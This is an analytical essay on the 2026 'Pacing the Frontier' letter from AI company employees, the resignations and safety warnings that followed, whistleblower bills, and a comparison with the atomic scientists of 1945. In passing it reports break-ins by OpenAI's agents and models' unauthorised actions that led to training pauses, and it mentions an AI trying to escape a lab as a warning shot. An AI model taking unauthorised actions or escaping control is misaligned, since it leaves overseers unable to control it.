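The comments on akrolsmir's copy of the list come from 65 named signers and five anonymous ones, and they show that people who signed the same short text disagreed widely. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every future he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and just wanted the option. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that trying to pace development could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather somebody planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis.

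They also disagreed about who should be in charge. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave what he called a conflicted endorsement, because he distrusted what any government might do with such a powerful technology. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going. So the total of 1,134 counts people who wanted the tools to exist, but it doesn't measure how many wanted to use them.

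A few employees criticised their own companies or the industry as a whole. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Another Anthropic employee wrote anonymously that politicians still suspected the companies' claims were marketing, while insiders were debating whether AI would pass beyond human control "in two years or four".

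Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, compared with almost half of those who signed the Right to Warn letter. The 2024 letter was a complaint about the signers' own employers, whereas the 2026 letter was a request to the government that one chief executive had also signed, so the lower share does not show that employees had become half as frightened. Under those conditions, it is surprising that 267 people still withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online. An anonymous signature adds to the total but does less to encourage others, because hesitant colleagues cannot see that someone they work with has signed.

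### How the companies responded

The two companies with the most signers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it was glad to see "broad agreement across the field" on the need for tools to pace and slow AI development. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. Meta declined to comment, although its AI division's chief scientist had signed.

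In a podcast interview released the same day as the letter, Altman said much the same as the signers. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", he said, to give society time to adapt. He added that the companies would have to do this without appearing to collude or to be trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, also listed antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, among the obstacles to coordination.

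These endorsements make the letter weaker evidence of its signers' courage than the number of signatures suggests. At Anthropic, at least, an employee who signed was agreeing with something the company had said publicly in June. But the endorsements also removed a reason for other employees to keep quiet, because a manager could hardly object to a request the company had praised.

The signers had addressed their request to the US government, which had shown that it could act when it saw a threat to national security. Earlier that year it had blocked the release of new models by both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AFP. The companies complied voluntarily, and the government later reversed its orders. But the signers had asked for an international system, and building one is much harder than holding back two companies at home.

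### Resignations, and agreement from those who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was one of the July signers. He resigned publicly in September, on Monday the 7th according to Nolan and on Tuesday the 8th according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He had spent three years on AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

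Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. Hiring more safety researchers would do less to answer the charge against Anthropic, since the people he was describing there were already worried.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, mostly from OpenAI, but this time, as Nolan points out, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, and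 added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that the researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He wrote that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also claimed that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This is his impression of his colleagues, though the number of chief scientists on the July list is consistent with it.

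Hubinger and Marks were plainly responding to Coxon, so this is one of the clearer cases in 2026 of one speaker prompting others. How much he changed their willingness to speak is less clear. Hubinger had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier and may have needed only an occasion to speak. But his statement that his own employer had no plan for its central safety problem went well beyond anything in the July text.

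Coxon gave up his job at a financially costly time, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Hubinger and Marks took a different kind of risk by describing the company in this way while still working there, shortly before investors would be asking about it.

That summer, both companies took steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, and Nolan thinks concern among staff was part of the reason. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Executives of both companies denied that safety and capability were fundamentally in conflict, arguing that more powerful models also followed their users' intentions better most of the time. They accepted that the consequences could be worse when such a model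 went wrong.

At the beginning of October David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, left because he thought the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI needed. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a Drudge Retort post by LampLighter (2026), passed on a news report that described him as one of a growing number of employees raising alarms from within the industry. In November more than two dozen sources told Axios that researchers and executives at the leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models at all, a question that the drafters of the July letter had carefully left open. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that some researchers had called for a pause in training and that several employees doubted that management took safety seriously.

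### Whistleblower protection at the end of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont responded quickly to Coxon's resignation, saying he agreed and promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Grassley's more modest bill had already been pending for more than a year. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that fails if any member objects. On 5 November The Legal 500 still described the bill as pending.

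Two days before that, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will have to be reintroduced, and Grassley will no longer chair the committee. The bill has supporters in both parties, including Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who has said that people who identify threats must be able to speak up without fear of retaliation.

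House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to use industry contacts to find out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. Democrats have signalled that in the new Congress they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of such incidents. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, the development that most worried the July signers. Obernolte, her co-author on the original bill, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

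## How AI researchers' position compares with that of 1945

*Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) appeared ten days after AI employees published "Pacing the Frontier" and compared the builders of frontier AI to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, wrote that the project's scientists were deeply concerned almost from the start but felt powerless to limit the technology. This describes Szilard and Bohr better than most of their colleagues. Rotblat remembered that most scientists at Los Alamos were content to leave the bomb's use to others, and Higinbotham hardly worried until he saw the first test. Posner's description of powerlessness also fits the war better than the months after it, when scientists helped to stop a bill in Congress.

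Other writers took up the comparison after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* used Oppenheimer as the model for AI researchers who speak out, although he stayed out of the scientists' movement and asked others to keep quiet. In Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*, Samuel Jay of MSU Denver compared the warnings to "what we were hearing out of New Mexico" before the army dropped the bomb. The army kept the laboratory secret, so the public heard nothing from New Mexico before then.

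The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* revisited the magazine's articles from 1945. One editorial, published days after Hiroshima, argued that only a powerful international body could prevent the end of humanity. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asked why people keep building something they fear. He searched a history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers. He concluded that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably build it.

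Few of these writers ask whether an AI researcher is in a better or worse position to speak than a physicist was in 1945. The table compares their positions in seven ways.

| | Project scientists, autumn 1945 | AI researchers, 2023 to 2026 | Is speaking easier or harder for AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speech | Espionage Act and army clearance | Contracts and company shares | Easier legally, harder financially |
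| Employer | The army, with universities hiring | Several rival companies | Easier after leaving; mixed for those who stay |
| Evidence of danger | Two ruined cities | Incidents and forecasts | Harder |
| Expert opinion | Near agreement on the physics | Wide disagreement about the risk | Harder |
| Leaders | Most backed the disputed bill | Many endorse warnings | Easier, at least for mild warnings |
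| Government | Wanted control, and had a bill | Slow to regulate | Safer for individuals, harder to organise |
| Professional interest | The bill threatened their research | A slowdown would threaten their work | Harder |

### Contracts, shares and rival employers

A project scientist who gave away secrets in October 1945 risked prison, while an AI researcher who breaks a confidentiality agreement is more likely to face a lawsuit. AI researchers can also lawfully discuss more. The Chicago scientists had to wait for the Smyth report before they could explain in public why the secret would not last. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control atomic energy, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that AI technology is more international and more public than nuclear technology was.

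The financial risk is greater now, as Kokotajlo's and Coxon's departures showed, because nobody at the Met Lab held equity in the project. Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, but nobody is offering that exchange, so his claim is untested. People who are only fairly worried are probably more likely to stay quiet because of money, and a cascade would need them to join in.

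Having several possible employers also makes it easier for AI researchers to speak publicly. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a researcher who loses one job over a public statement may find another. Physicists had similar options by late 1945, when universities were competing for them. But competition also gives AI researchers a reason to stay silent that the physicists had lost by the time Germany surrendered. An employee who thinks his company is more careful than its rivals may fear that criticising it would help them. Coxon said that a similar belief kept people at Anthropic in the race.

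Secrecy can also help one side win an argument. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves answered critics of his forecasts by pointing to their ignorance. He expected the United States and its allies to control most of the world's good uranium, but treated the effort to buy it as a state secret, so few people could check his reasoning. An AI company has a milder advantage over outsiders who have not seen its newest model, but much less of one over its own staff, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss.

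### Evidence and expert disagreement

After Hiroshima, scientists did not have to persuade anyone that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but AI researchers are warning of a catastrophe that has not happened. Zaidi and Dafoe think accident risks from AI are harder to recognise because they are subtler, depend more on theory and can seem far-fetched. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not show that AI could kill everyone, and a researcher who warns of human extinction still risks looking foolish.

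The contrast is smaller than it appears, though, because the scientists' case for international control rested on a future arms race and a future war, and Hiroshima had not proved that either would happen. Many people had not yet grasped how large such a war could be. At a public hearing that autumn, Groves shocked the audience by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties.

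Physicists did agree that there was no secret to the atomic bomb and no defence against it. The dispute was mostly about when the Soviet Union would have one. Groves gave various estimates, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years, while scientists expected it within a few.

AI experts disagree about the danger itself. Hubinger's estimate was above 10 per cent, whereas Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50 per cent and did not expect to become much surer before the matter was decided. Both men had chosen to speak, so their estimates don't show what the whole field thinks. The AI Impacts poll covered more people, but it was taken in 2022, before ChatGPT, and is a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

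Survey answers can depend as much on the wording of the question as on what respondents know. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 2017 survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine learning conferences. Some answered a question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 44 years. Others answered a nearly identical question about when every occupation could be fully automated, and their forecast gave an even chance within 121 years.

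Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, concluded that the researchers were giving socially acceptable answers to a question they could not answer. A commenter on his essay offered a less damning explanation, which was that the second group had first estimated dates for specific jobs and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. Either explanation is a reason to distrust a precise figure.

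This disagreement makes it harder for AI researchers to speak out. Almost any physicist in 1945 would have backed up a colleague who said there was no secret to keep, but when an AI researcher says that superintelligence may kill everyone, an equally qualified colleague may call it hype. The researcher also has to explain why a 10 per cent chance is worth worrying about, which Urey never had to do in *Collier's*.

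### Leaders, governments and self-interest

A junior physicist who opposed the May-Johnson bill had to contradict Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer, who all supported it. AI employees have had more agreement from their leaders, and an employee takes little risk by repeating what his chief executive has just said. Amodei signed the July letter. After Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, all spoke publicly about the danger. Denver7 described their statements as a series of calls for a slowdown.

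People can stay quiet because they think their leaders already speak for them. The Los Alamos association held back its statement in September 1945 because its members believed Oppenheimer was already making their case. Employees of AI companies who trust their chief executive to press governments for a slowdown may leave it to him, at least until he shakes that trust. Hubinger and Marks did not wait, but they were senior, and it is less clear that a new employee would feel free to do the same.

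The two governments' positions differ even more. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two projects "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it, and understood exactly what it was doing. The first two claims are right and distinguish the bomb from AI, which private companies are building. The third overstates the government's understanding. McMahon's senators needed lessons in physics, and even military planners did not know how many bombs they had. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year.

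The War Department's bill gave scientists something to oppose, and delay helped them. For AI researchers who want regulation, delay helps the companies, which can carry on while Congress does nothing. This makes it harder to organise, though an individual is probably safer asking a government for a law than attacking a bill his employer wants. The US government briefly blocked new models in 2026, but that was a decision about particular products.

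The physicists had a selfish reason to speak out as well as a moral one, because the May-Johnson bill threatened their freedom to do research. Many AI researchers would lose interesting work, and perhaps a great deal of money, if AI development slowed down. This gives them more reason to keep quiet, but it also makes them more convincing when they speak out. This applies less to safety researchers, whose jobs become more important if others believe that AI is dangerous.

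Audiences cannot always see a scientist's interests. *Strange Stability* (2026), a review of a book on the nuclear age, retells how the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became known for an article in *Scientific American* opposing a weapon. Their first draft had supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors helped reverse its position. Later activists took the two men as models of the independent scientist, unaware that they also had contracts with weapons makers, whereas Hubinger's readers can see who employs him.

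### Will there be a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about why people wait for permission to worry. He starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. When two actors pretended not to care, the real student reacted only 10 per cent of the time. The explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others looked worried, so they all misled one another.

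Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. People leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge, so nobody will look silly for reacting. He argues that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People will be able to dispute any sign short of AGI by saying that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. Even leading experts can misjudge how close they are. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later.

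*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* defines a fire alarm as an achievement that nearly everyone would accept as a sign that AGI is close. It distinguishes this from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which shows that something is dangerous. By these definitions, the break-ins of July 2026 were warning shots. People reacted to them differently, as Altman noticed.

Within a day of Hiroshima, it was common knowledge that one bomb could destroy a city. Yudkowsky thinks no event will make the danger of AI common knowledge in this way. The scientists soon formed associations, but they did not organise public opposition to the government until October, when they had a bill to oppose and had begun to lose trust in their leaders. Common knowledge of the danger was apparently not enough, and many scientists also needed something definite to do about it.

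Scientists hesitated for two months after the destruction of two cities, so a smaller AI incident is unlikely to make all AI researchers speak out at once. This supports Yudkowsky's advice not to wait for an alarm, but the history also suggests that an alarm may be less necessary than he thinks. Franck's committee and Szilard's petitioners acted before Hiroshima, and the July letter's request was worded carefully enough that more than a thousand AI employees signed it while still disagreeing about how close the danger was.

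Yudkowsky also wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could call AGI imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened". By September 2026, Hubinger and others were saying something at least as alarming under their own names. Yudkowsky could reply that he had allowed that the signs might become blatant very late, or that the anonymous signers in July show that fear remains.

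Hiroshima is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim because the bombing was a use of the technology, not an early warning of it. He uses the headlines about it to show how late most people learn that a technology exists. Fermi's first working nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, would be a closer parallel to an early alarm, but the army kept it secret, so nobody can know how the rest of the profession would have reacted.

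One case also can't show how much the bill mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend learning from how people formed beliefs and made decisions, and relying less on how things turned out. The letters from October 1945 are good evidence that the bill moved particular people, but they can't show whether they would have stayed quiet until Christmas without it, because Oppenheimer's requests for patience and the army's rules were holding them back.

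When Denver7's reporter asked whether the world needed a disaster before it took AI seriously, Jay answered, "Probably." In polls taken after Hiroshima in 1945, most Americans thought other countries would get the bomb, but most still wanted to keep the secret. A disaster involving AI could similarly persuade people that their own country had to have the most powerful systems.

### Marketing, and whether the danger is real

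Critics have said since 2023 that when AI companies warn of extinction, they are advertising how powerful their products are. Coxon addressed this charge in September 2026, writing that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt". His denial is weak evidence, because someone taking part in a marketing stunt would also deny it. The risks that he took by resigning, and that Hubinger took by speaking while still employed, are better evidence that they were sincere.

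The objection applies more strongly to chief executives, who can talk about danger in general terms while their companies keep training larger models. Even then, a warning can be both sincere and good for business, and neither shows whether it is correct.

Another objection is that the comparison assumes what AI researchers still have to prove. The bomb had already worked by the time the scientists went to Washington, but calling AI the new atomic bomb can make extinction sound like an equally established fact. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

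The strength of this objection depends on how the comparison is used. To study why experts speak out, a researcher needs to know only that they believe in the danger and what they risk by saying so. But an advocate of an international authority for AI has to show separately that the danger is real, because the destruction of Hiroshima isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

The history also gives less support to expert warnings than people who cite it may expect. The scientists were right about the physics, but the movement claimed that countries would use atomic bombs in the next war, and nobody used one in Korea. Tallarita observes that the bomb has not wiped out humanity, "at least not yet", and has plausibly made another world war less likely. The Nation draws the opposite lesson from the same eighty years, noting the close calls and finding the 1945 argument hardly weakened. It is hard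 to tell from one history whether the scientists exaggerated the danger or the world has been lucky.

### What the Baruch plan implies for AI agreements

The July signers wanted tools that would let countries slow AI down together, so the failure of international control is an obvious precedent. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think so many things were working against an agreement that better policymaking would probably not have secured one. They also think that by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

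Some of the obstacles they describe could return with AI. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as a threat because inspectors who saw enough to catch a secret bomb programme would also have seen enough to help somebody attack it. Inspectors of AI data centres could pose a similar problem if checking what a company was training also showed them how the company trained it.

The order of the steps was another difficulty. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, but the United States could then have abandoned the process and kept both the information and its bombs. In any agreement that takes effect in stages, one side is likely to give up more first, and it has to trust the other side to continue.

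Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to control than atomic energy in several ways. AI is already a large part of the economy, entering the field costs less, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than they can check what an AI developer is doing. Also, once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage, so a government might never feel that it had enough.

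Some conditions are better now than in 1945. A 2021 assessment held that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and were less directly opposed. In 1946 the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had none, which made it hard to design a transition to international control that was safe for both. The assessment suggested that equal strength might have made a bargain easier. American and Chinese companies are both building advanced AI, so neither country has a monopoly like the American one of 1945, although each may still hope to pull ahead.

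Others conclude that governments should aim for something smaller than the authority Baruch proposed. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single body with a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers, used partial measures to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and cites the later SALT agreements on nuclear arms as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate.

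SALT is only partly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement in 1972, after they had built enormous arsenals, and the treaties did little to reduce them. By then each side could retaliate after an attack, so it could accept a limit without risking defeat. If AI development never reaches a similar stage, governments may have to agree to limits while each still thinks it could win.

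In 1946 the scientists gave far more energy to civilian control than to examining American plans for international control, according to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote. AI researchers could unintentionally do the same, since Congress can pass a whistleblower law by itself but an international agreement requires other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that international control needed support from officials who cared mainly about American power. Such officials supported it for a while, but gave up quickly once the Soviet Union resisted. The July letter is mild enough for similar people to endorse today, but they might withdraw their support the first time Beijing refused.
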